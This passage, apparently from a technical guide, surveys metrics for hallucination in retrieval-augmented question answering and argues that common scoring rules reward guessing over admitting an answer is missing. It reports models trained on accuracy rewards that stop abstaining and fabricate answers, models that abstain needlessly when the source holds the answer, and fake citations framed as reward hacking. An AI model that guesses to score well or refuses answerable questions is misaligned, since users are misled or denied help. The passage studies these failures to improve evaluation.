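|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, without retrieval | 33.9 | 76% | 34.5 | 75% |
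| Plain RAG | 34.7 | 51% | 33.9 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned RAG | 44.5 | 53% | 43.9 | 52% |
| RAG trained to maximize F1 (MMOA-RAG) | 46.3 | 32% | 46.9 | 30% |
| Jia and colleagues' system | 47.9 | 21% | 48.4 | 25% |

The system without retrieval and plain RAG differ by less than a point on F1, and with Llama3-8B the system without retrieval scores higher. But about three quarters of its answers contain unsupported claims, compared with half for plain RAG. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the system without retrieval wasn't given the material that the judge checked its answers against, and its fine-tuning probably trained it to imitate the short style of the reference answers. Both points help explain how the two systems can have similar F1 scores even though their answers differ in support.

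Fine-tuned RAG is a fairer comparison, since it had the sources. Fine-tuning raised F1 by about 10 points with both models, but the hallucination rate, the share of answers with unsupported claims, also rose slightly. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss that increase.

Still, F1 and support often improve together. MMOA-RAG, whose training rewards only F1, has a much lower hallucination rate than plain RAG. Jia and colleagues reduced the rate further by subtracting a small penalty from the reward:

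**reward = F1 − 0.08 × estimated hallucination risk.**

A small neural network estimates the risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, from activity inside the model as it writes the answer. F1 also rose slightly, so the answers became better supported without matching the reference less closely. The hallucination rates depend on the judge, but a second judge from another model family gave similar rates for the new system on the two models where this check was run. On Qwen3-8B, the two judges gave rates of 21.2% and 21.1%.

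### Word overlap with the source

The simplest way to check support is to count shared words again, using the source in place of the reference answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* proposed a metric of this kind called *K-Precision*, where K stands for "knowledge":

**K-Precision = response tokens that also occur in the source ÷ all response tokens.**

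Suppose the source consists of the revenue table and the annual report's sentence "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million". With SQuAD's clean-up, the six responses from the running example score as follows.

| | Response | Tokens found in the source | K-Precision | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "$24 million" | 2 of 2 | 1 | Accept |
| B | "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million" | 6 of 6 | 1 | Accept |
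| C | "$42 million" | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | Reject |
| D | "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil" | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | Reject as it stands |
| E | "24,000,000 dollars" | 0 of 2 | 0 | Accept |
| F | "The report does not say" | 0 of 4 | 0 | Reject |

B no longer loses marks for being a full sentence, because the source contains its words. A pass mark of 0.6 would accept A and B and reject C and D, which no pass mark for token-level F1 could do. E still fails because the amount appears in a different form in the source.

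But K-Precision doesn't measure whether the response combines the source's words correctly. "$20 million" scores 1, although it is the figure for 2023, and so does "Revenue in 2023 was $24 million", which the report contradicts. K-Precision also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so it needs to be paired with a metric that does.

#### Why the overlap must run in one direction

An older metric, *Knowledge-F1*, is the usual F1 between the response and the source. It makes sense only if the two texts should have the same content. A good answer uses a small part of the source, so its recall (the share of the source's words it repeats) should be low.

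Suppose the source has 100 tokens. Answer A shares both of its tokens with the source, so its Knowledge-F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 100) = 0.04. Answer D shares three of its seven tokens, so it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (7 + 100) = 0.06. The answer with an unsupported claim scores higher than the fully supported one because it is longer and shares more tokens with the source. A response that copied the whole source would score 1. K-Precision avoids this problem by dividing the number of shared tokens by the length of the response alone.

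#### How well it agrees with people

The study that introduced K-Precision tested these metrics on four models from 2022 and 2023: Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The models answered questions from three datasets, using passages that contained the answers. People then rated whether the passages supported each response fully, partially or not at all. Of the 544 responses left after cases with irrelevant passages were removed, the raters marked 85.3% as fully supported, 9% as partially supported and 5.7% as unsupported.

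The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the responses matched those ratings, with partial support counted as unsupported. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

| Method of comparing the response with the source | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 0.24 |
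| BERTScore F1 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge-F1 | −0.10 |
| Recall of the source's words | −0.14 |

BERTScore can recognize paraphrases that K-Precision misses, but its F1 was useless here, partly because F1 also measures how much of the source the response covers. BERTScore precision, which measures only how closely each response token matches one in the source, reached 0.23. K-Precision also measures only whether the response's tokens appear in the source, and it did twice as well. Exact words may be better evidence of support than similar ones, since a changed name or number can have a vector close to the original's.

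K-Precision's correlation of 0.50 is good for such a simple metric, but it still misjudges many individual responses. The correlation also rests on only about 80 responses without full support. Partially supported responses tended to use the passage's wording with a few details changed, which is hard for word overlap to catch. In one example, the passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 miles per hour and GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour", but most of the surrounding words matched.

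K-Precision can also be low because of a model's style rather than hallucination. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 had an average K-Precision of 94.0 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 had 65.5. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 is less faithful. That may be true, but some of the gap could be because GPT-3.5 writes full sentences in its own words, and each word that isn't in the passage lowers the score even if the claim is supported.

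### Similarity to the source

Embedding models can also be used to compare a response with its source, but an experiment from December 2025 suggests that they can fail badly. The experiment set thresholds for embedding-based detectors to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers they wrongly flagged.

| Type of hallucination | Faithful answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
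| Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| Wrong answers from the HaluEval dataset | 100% |
| Hallucinations from the RAGTruth dataset | 88% |

A swapped-in answer is usually about another subject, so its embedding is far from the source's, but a plausible wrong answer shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a good one. The detectors could catch nearly all the wrong answers in HaluEval only by rejecting every faithful answer as well.

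The experiment has a single author, and its figures should be read with some caution. The paper describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote them when the dataset's makers asked it for wrong answers. The RAGTruth figure rests on only 65 answers labeled faithful, and some of those labels may be wrong. Yu and colleagues report that a second round of labeling on 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. A detector that correctly flags an answer with an unmarked hallucination would be scored as wrong under the original labels.

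The author recommends an LLM judge instead, because GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% of the faithful HaluEval answers as hallucinations. But it caught only 67% of the actual hallucinations, while the embedding methods had to catch about 95%, so part of its advantage comes from an easier target. Its result still shows that reading the source and the answer together can separate faithful from hallucinated answers in many cases where embeddings can't.

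Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They used BERTScore to compare responses with their sources and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a detector's precision across all levels of recall. They put chance performance at 0.50.

| Dataset | Type of response | BERTScore against the source |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Answers to questions | 0.83 |
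| Begin CMU | Conversation | 0.70 |
| Begin TC | Conversation | 0.67 |
| HaluEval Dial | Conversation | 0.61 |
| Begin WoW | Conversation about Wikipedia topics | 0.43 |

BERTScore did well on HaluEval's questions, where the embedding detectors had rejected every good answer, but scored below chance on Begin WoW. Even its scores of 0.70 and 0.67 on two datasets overstate how well it detects hallucinations. At the best threshold Kulkarni and colleagues found for those datasets, BERTScore labeled every response a hallucination, which scores reasonably well because hallucinations are so common there.

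The two HaluEval results can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a test has 100 faithful answers with similarities to the source between 0.6 and 0.8. Of its 100 hallucinations, 90 score below 0.5 and 10 score above 0.8. A detector that flags everything below 0.5 catches 90 hallucinations with no false alarms, and the area under its curve is 0.90. But to catch 95 hallucinations, it must raise the threshold above 0.8, and then it flags all 100 faithful answers. A few hallucinations that closely resemble the source can make a detector useless when it has to catch nearly all of them, while having much less effect on its average performance.

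This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the first experiment reportedly had false alarm rates above 90% at other targets too. The methods also differ, since BERTScore compares individual tokens rather than whole texts. Neither experiment supports using similarity to the source as a general test. A developer would need labeled responses from their own system to know whether it works there.

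### Checking one claim at a time

A more precise approach divides the response into claims and checks each one against the source. The checker may be an LLM judge or an *entailment model*, a neural network trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Yu and colleagues use an LLM judge in four steps.

1. A language model splits each sentence of the response into claims that can be understood on their own. It doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.
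2. The judge compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source and labels it *entailed* (it follows from the source), *contradicted* or *baseless* (the source neither supports nor contradicts it).
3. The judge checks each claim again with the whole source in view, because the evidence may be spread over several chunks.
4. If any claim is contradicted or baseless, the method flags the whole response.

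In the running example, D's figure is entailed but its claim about Brazil is baseless, so the method flags the response. C is contradicted. If the 2024 figure were deleted from the report, the remembered answer "$24 million" would become baseless, even though it would match the reference perfectly.

Splitting the response mainly helps to locate the error. When GPT-4o-mini looked for hallucinations with a single prompt, its F1 for identifying hallucinated responses was 0.727, compared with 0.776 for the full method. For marking the hallucinated words themselves, the scores were 0.081 and 0.404. (These F1 scores combine a detector's precision and recall and have nothing to do with word overlap with a reference.)

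The result also depends on which model acts as the judge. On a larger set of 2,675 responses, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GLM-4.7 raised recall from 0.920 to 0.992 but lowered precision from 0.781 to 0.663. GLM-4.7 missed almost no hallucinations, but about a third of the responses it flagged were good.

#### A high score without a source

Many tools report a *faithfulness* score, which is the share of claims that pass the check. One version counts only claims that the source supports, while another also counts baseless claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

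| Response | Source | Share of claims supported | Share of claims not contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil" | The report | 0.5 | 1 |
| C: "$42 million" | The report | 0 | 0 |
| C: "$42 million" | None | 0 | 1 |

The second version gives D full marks because the report contains nothing about Brazil. It also gives full marks to a fabricated figure if there is no source.

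Bal and Puhan (2026) encountered this problem in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where they used a tool called DeepEval to measure faithfulness. They tested five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions, and also had the model answer without any passages. Faithfulness scores were between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it, even though the model had no source to be faithful to when it answered without retrieval.

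Bal and Puhan recognize this as an artifact of the metric, since an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist. Abstentions may have contributed, because the prompt told the model to say when it had insufficient evidence, and such a response contains few claims that could fail. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, which could have raised all the scores.

They recommend reading faithfulness together with *answer relevancy*, which measures how directly a response addresses the question. This exposed the problem in their experiment, where relevancy was 0.287 without passages and at least 0.658 with them. But it wouldn't catch every fabrication. If the report omitted the 2024 figure, "$42 million" would be a direct answer that nothing in the report contradicted, so it could score well on both measures. Counting only supported claims solves the problem more directly.

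### Natural hallucinations and unreliable labels

How well any of these detectors works depends on which hallucinations it has to find. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 responses that three language models wrote without being asked to make mistakes. Up to six human annotators judged each sentence against the source. During training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time.

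The researchers tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older datasets. The table gives detection F1 for two of these detectors: an LLM judge using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Origin of the hallucinations | LLM judge | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
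| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval and much worse on natural errors. HaluEval's errors were written on request, and such errors seem to have recognizable features that a detector can learn without properly checking the source. A good or bad result on HaluEval is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a real system. No detector in the comparison reached 0.70 on natural hallucinations. On TRIVIA+, the LLM judge caught 82% of the hallucinated responses, but 40% of the responses it flagged were faithful.

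Chen and colleagues also had a language model relabel the benchmark's test responses, and its labels agreed with the human ones in 74.9% of cases. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with a language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| LLM judge with an optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
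| Fine-tuned detector | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The two judges appear to improve greatly because they make many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels. The fine-tuned detector gains much less. By contrast, randomly flipping 15% of the human labels lowered the measured F1 of every detector to about 0.61, so the type of label error matters as well as the number. A team that uses one language model to check another's verdicts may mistake agreement between models for accuracy.

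Training the fine-tuned detector with 15% of its labels wrong also lowered its true F1, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638. The judge with three examples in its prompt hardly changed, presumably because it had so few labels to learn from.

TRIVIA+ may leave out many of the responses most likely to pass an F1 check, those that repeat the reference answer and add something unsupported. To find likely hallucinations efficiently, the researchers chose questions on which the largest of the three models gave an answer that shared almost no words with the reference. However, they found that detectors performed about equally well at different levels of overlap, which suggests that the selection did not make the benchmark much easier.

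## Do the metrics reward a guess over an admission that the answer is missing?

A model that can't find the answer in its source can either say so or guess. In the running example, response F wrongly abstains, but this does less harm than C, the fabricated "$42 million". None of the three metrics gives F a higher score than C. The similarity scores below are the illustrative ones used earlier.

| Metric | F: abstention | C: fabricated figure |
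|---|---|---|
| Token-level F1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Execution match | 0 | 0 |

F1 gives an abstention 0 unless it shares a word with the reference. "The report gives no figure for 2024, but revenue was $20 million in 2023" would score 0.13 for the word "million". Execution match gives 0 because a system that abstains writes no query. Semantic similarity gives a low score that depends on the embedding model and the wording of the abstention, not on whether the model was right to abstain.

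### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns w and an abstention earns a. If the model's guess has a chance p of being right, it earns on average

p + (1 − p) × w.

Guessing therefore pays whenever

**p > (a − w) ÷ (1 − w).**

With token-level F1 and answers of the form "$24 million", a wrong answer scores 0.5 and an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5p on average, which is more than 0 even if the model has no chance of being right. Over 100 such questions, a model with a 10% chance on each would average 0.55 by guessing, with 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and 0 by abstaining every time.

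Exact match and execution match reward guessing, even though they give no credit for a wrong answer. A wrong guess scores zero, the same as an abstention, so a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of success.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

One remedy is to include questions that a system should decline to answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original dataset. Paid workers wrote them so that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A system that guesses when asked for the treaty's name will pick the Act.

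On an unanswerable question, SQuAD 2.0 gives an abstention 1 and any other response 0, for both exact match and F1. If the report in the running example ended with 2023, response F, which abstains, would score 1. "$42 million" would score 0, and so would "$24 million" recalled from training, even though it gets full marks against an ordinary reference.

Abstaining on an answerable question still scores 0, so a model has to weigh two risks. Let q be the chance that the question is unanswerable, and s the F1 the model can expect if it has an answer. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × s. Answering pays if

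**s > q ÷ (1 − q).**

| Chance that the question is unanswerable (q) | Expected F1 needed for answering to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 |

For a model that can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions, q is the share of unanswerable questions in the test. If every reference looks like "$24 million", a made-up figure scores 0.5 on each answerable question. Always guessing then scores higher than always abstaining if fewer than a third of the questions are unanswerable. In the Greek test by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, where a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, always guessing in this way would score 0.375 under SQuAD 2.0's rule, and always abstaining would score 0.25.

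About half the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test set have no answer in the passage, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 out of 100. The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 got 66.3, and people got 89.5.

A better system estimates q for each question. The 2018 systems did this and abstained when the estimate passed a threshold researchers had tuned to maximize F1. Tuning the threshold worked slightly better than choosing the more likely option, possibly because only a third of the training questions are unanswerable. A threshold tuned on a benchmark may be wrong for a company whose staff nearly always ask about things in the documents.

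Some labels are also wrong. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 had an answer in the paragraph, and a system that gave that answer would have scored 0 on the question.

### The argument that benchmarks encourage guessing

Most well-known benchmarks have no rule like SQuAD 2.0's, which gives credit for abstaining when the passage doesn't contain the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues in six steps that this omission helps explain why language models still make things up.

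1. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text has no errors.
2. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know.
3. Developers choose and adjust their models partly by scores on popular benchmarks.
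4. Most of these benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.
5. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, while an abstention is certain to earn 0.
6. Development therefore favors models that guess.

Researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a made-up answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

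The first step matters less in grounded question answering, because the model can read the fact instead of remembering it. But the fifth step applies to any model, including one with retrieval, because binary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

The sixth step, a claim about what developers do, has the least evidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to answer, but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because a model has about equally little information in both cases but an honest response to each would be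 different.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, adds experiments on SimpleQA. This is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that models answer without a source. Two OpenAI models got the following results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
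|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. This supports the claim that accuracy favors guessing, but it doesn't show that developers build models that guess as a result. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on tests like this one.

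#### Can a model know when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better scoring can't solve the problem. In their view, a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal record of its own knowledge, so it can learn to produce the words "I don't know" but can't determine when they are warranted. They accept that incentives may make guesses less frequent, but argue that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. Their own system compares each proposed answer with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

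GPT-5-mini's results count against the strong form of this view. When prompted to make its best guess if unsure, it answered 98.5% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were right. Without that instruction, it answered only 36.8%, and 43% of those answers were right. If its abstentions were unrelated to whether it could answer correctly, the two success rates should have been about the same. Still, more than half of its answers were wrong even without the instruction, so there is good reason to check answers by some external means.

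### Penalties for wrong answers

Another remedy is to take points away for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above 1/2. If a wrong answer costs L points, the break-even chance is L ÷ (1 + L).

| Scoring rule | Wrong answer | Abstention | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is |
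|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level F1, "$24 million" format | 0.5 | 0 | Anything, even 0% |
| Exact match or execution match | 0 | 0 | Above 0% |
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | 0 | Above 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | −3 | 0 | Above 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | −9 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Token-level F1 with credit for abstaining | 0.5 | 0.75 | Above 50% |

(The 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the later version.)

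In the last row, a wrong answer still earns 0.5 in partial credit, so a test based on F1 would have to give an abstention 0.75 to discourage guesses with less than an even chance of being right. It is simpler to mark each answer right or wrong first and then apply the penalty.

School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the idea of stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adapt to it. They tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA.

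| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every score, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. In that case, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the prompt mainly helped the models without the safeguard, since they could then hold back some weak guesses themselves. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

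With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

#### CRAG's scale

*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, includes a penalty in its main score. It sorts responses into four classes and calls the average score *truthfulness*.

| Class | Description | Score |
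|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Correct, with no hallucinated content | 1 |
| Acceptable | Useful, with at most minor errors | 0.5 |
| Missing | "I don't know", an empty response or a request to clarify the question | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | −1 |

In the running example, A, B and E would score 1, F would score 0 and C would score −1. This ordering matches the human verdicts and puts the abstention above the fabricated figure. D can't be rated perfect, because nothing in the report supports its claim about Brazil. It would score 0.5 if the grader considered the claim a minor error, and −1 if not.

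The half mark for an acceptable answer also raises the break-even point. If a model can give an acceptable answer at best, guessing has an expected score of 0.5p − (1 − p), where p is the probability that the guess is acceptable. Guessing therefore scores better than admitting the answer is missing only when p is above 2/3.

An average truthfulness of 0 on this scale could come from a system that never answers or from one that gives as many perfect answers as incorrect ones. *Honest AI* (2024) used the same scale to score small language models fine-tuned to say "I don't know". In that paper, retrieval alone did not prevent hallucination, since Gemini 1.5 Pro still hallucinated severely when given raw web pages.

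### Unanswerable database questions

Execution match needs a special rule for questions that the database can't answer, because they have no reference query. Such questions are common in practice. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. It also describes EHRSQL 2024, a contest on electronic health records that rewarded systems for writing no query when a question was unanswerable, and penalized both wrong queries and attempts to answer unanswerable questions.

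The effect of such a rule depends on the size of the penalty. As an illustration, suppose a correct query and a justified abstention each earn 1, a needless abstention earns 0 and any wrong query costs c. If 20% of questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should answer only if

0.8p − c × (1 − 0.8p) > 0.2,

where p is its chance of writing the right query for an answerable question. With no penalty, answering pays above p = 25%. With a penalty of 1, it pays above 75%.

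Saxer and colleagues built a test of 80 unanswerable questions about a cancer database, ten of each of eight types, and measured how often Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, recognized them. It recognized a little over a third when the prompt included written rules for abstaining, and close to 80% when the prompt also included examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. Adding the examples didn't lower its accuracy on 99 answerable questions. But the unanswerable examples were chosen from the same set of 80 as the ones most similar to the question being tested, so the model may have recognized a type of wording in some cases.

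The results varied greatly by type, though with ten questions per type each one counts for 10 percentage points.

| Type of question | Example | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a gene's product | Nearly 100% |
| Missing value | Genes overexpressed "in Martian cancer tissues" | 50% |
| Ambiguous column | "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" | 30% |

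The model received a description of the tables but not their contents. In the running example, the description showed that the database has no column for profit, but not that the table has no row for 2025. When more than one column fitted, the model often picked one and wrote a query without identifying the alternatives.

When a query failed to run, an automatic repair step showed the model the error message and asked for a correction, up to three times. This got rid of the errors but produced more incorrect results. Execution match gives 0 to both a failed query and a wrong result, so its score doesn't change when a visible failure becomes a wrong answer that a user might believe.

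### The risk of needless abstention

The main objection to rewarding abstention is that models will abstain when they could have answered. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* measured how often this happens. The researchers told four models to reply "I don't know" if the answer wasn't in the passages and couldn't be inferred from them. They tested each model with an irrelevant passage and again with the right one, and counted responses that contained "I don't know" or a similar phrase.

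| Model | Natural Questions: abstained with irrelevant passage | Natural Questions: abstained with right passage | HotpotQA: abstained with irrelevant passage | HotpotQA: abstained with right passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0% | 24.8% | 77.1% | 1.6% |
| Alpaca | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2 | 97.8% | 57.8% | 97.7% | 61.5% |

GPT-3.5 almost always abstained when it should have, but it also abstained on almost half of the Natural Questions items when the passage contained the answer. The irrelevant passages were easy to recognize because each ranked below 1,000th in a search for the question. A passage that almost answers the question, such as last year's report, would be a harder test. The experiment used instructions rather than penalties, and it tested models from 2022 and 2023. It therefore shows that the two errors can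 occur together, but not how large the problem is now.

The same figures show how much the mix of questions matters. If a test used SQuAD 2.0's rule and every answer to an answerable question was right, these models could score at most the following on Natural Questions.

| Model | Half of questions unanswerable | One in ten unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 83.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.5 | 57.2 |
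| Llama-2 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 50.0 | 90.0 |

Alpaca, which never abstains, comes last in one test and first in the other. A developer can't tell from a single average which model suits a particular use, but could tell from separate abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.

The Live Science article *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* makes a commercial version of the objection, arguing that many users would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries. It offers no data on chatbot users, only an analogy with an air-quality project whose displays got less attention when they flagged uncertainty. The article also argues that estimating uncertainty takes more computation. This is true of the safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which needs two answers and a comparison for every question. The article accepts that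 the extra computation is worthwhile in areas such as finance and medicine, where errors are expensive.

### What happens when the score becomes the reward

A developer can also use a score in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule then shapes the model's behavior directly, regardless of which models developers choose to release.

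*KARL* (2026) tested this on Natural Questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, including on other datasets, but the model stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at a high rate. This fits the arithmetic above. An abstention never scored higher than a wrong answer, so the reward gave the model no incentive to abstain.

Scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 discourages guessing, but *KARL* found that training with these rewards led to an "abstention trap", in which the model comes to abstain too much. This is probably because a model that is wrong more than half the time at first loses points by answering, so it learns to abstain and then makes too few attempts to discover which questions it could get right. A penalty can therefore work well for grading a finished model but poorly as a training reward.

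*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tried a more generous rule, which gave a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. By the break-even formula, a guess has a lower expected reward than abstaining unless it is certain to be right. A model could get full marks by always abstaining, but in practice it didn't. According to the paper, this is because the easiest way to earn the reward without changing the model's behavior much is to keep the answers it is confident about and express uncertainty about the rest.

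The open-weight model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier value.

Jia and colleagues showed that rewarding overlap with a reference doesn't always increase hallucination. Their comparison system was trained only to maximize F1, but it had sources to read, so it could raise its F1 by using them better as well as by guessing. Execution match, if used as a reward, would give a wrong query and an abstention the same score, as *KARL*'s first reward did. But *KARL*'s result comes from short factual questions, and a model that can inspect a database might learn to look for the answer rather than guess.

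## What changes when the source is very long?

The annual report in the running example has only one sentence and one short table about revenue. Real reports can have hundreds of pages, and some tests use sources of 200,000 tokens or more. A longer source contains more names and figures that a model can mistake for the answer, and more words that a wrong answer can match.

Suppose the full report also gives a competitor's 2024 revenue as $42 million, mentions an office in Brazil, states that all amounts are in dollars, and contains every ordinary word in the six responses. K-Precision, the share of a response's words that occur in the source, then changes as follows.

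| | Response | K-Precision, short source | K-Precision, full report | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "$24 million" | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| B | "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million" | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| C | "$42 million" | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| D | "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil" | 0.43 | 1 | Reject as it stands |
| E | "24,000,000 dollars" | 0 | 0.5 | Accept |
| F | "The report does not say" | 0 | 1 | Reject |

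Only E, the correct response, now scores below 1. The figure in C may be copied rather than invented, but the report still doesn't support it as the company's revenue. Similarity to the source has the same weakness if the software compares a response with each passage and keeps the best match. "Revenue in 2024 was $42 million" would closely match the sentence about the competitor.

Reference answers also become less complete as sources get longer. A long report might give revenue as $24 million in the summary and $23.9 million in the notes. If the test's makers wrote down only the first figure, "$23.9 million" would get a token-level F1 of 0.5, the same as the wrong answer "$42 million". Questions about long documents often need longer answers, and a false figure lowers F1 less in a long answer than in a short one.

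### F1 in LongBench

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) combined 21 datasets in English and Chinese in *LongBench*, an early collection of long-document tests whose English texts average 6,711 words. They scored question answering by word overlap, using F1 for seven of the eight datasets and ROUGE-L for the other. They acknowledged that these metrics may underrate models that write longer responses, but noted that LLM judges are expensive and have their own biases.

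They also asked the same questions without the sources to check how much the scores depended on them. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for two of the models.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5: without source | GPT-3.5: with source | Llama 2 (7B): without source | Llama 2 (7B): with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4.7 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 18.7 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 31.7 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
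| MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 15.0 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, Llama 2 scored no higher with the documents than without them. Its input was limited to about 4,000 tokens, so the researchers had to cut the middle out of longer inputs. Some of its score probably came from memory and some from partial credit for wrong answers. Its F1 of 25 on HotpotQA was therefore not evidence that it had used the documents.

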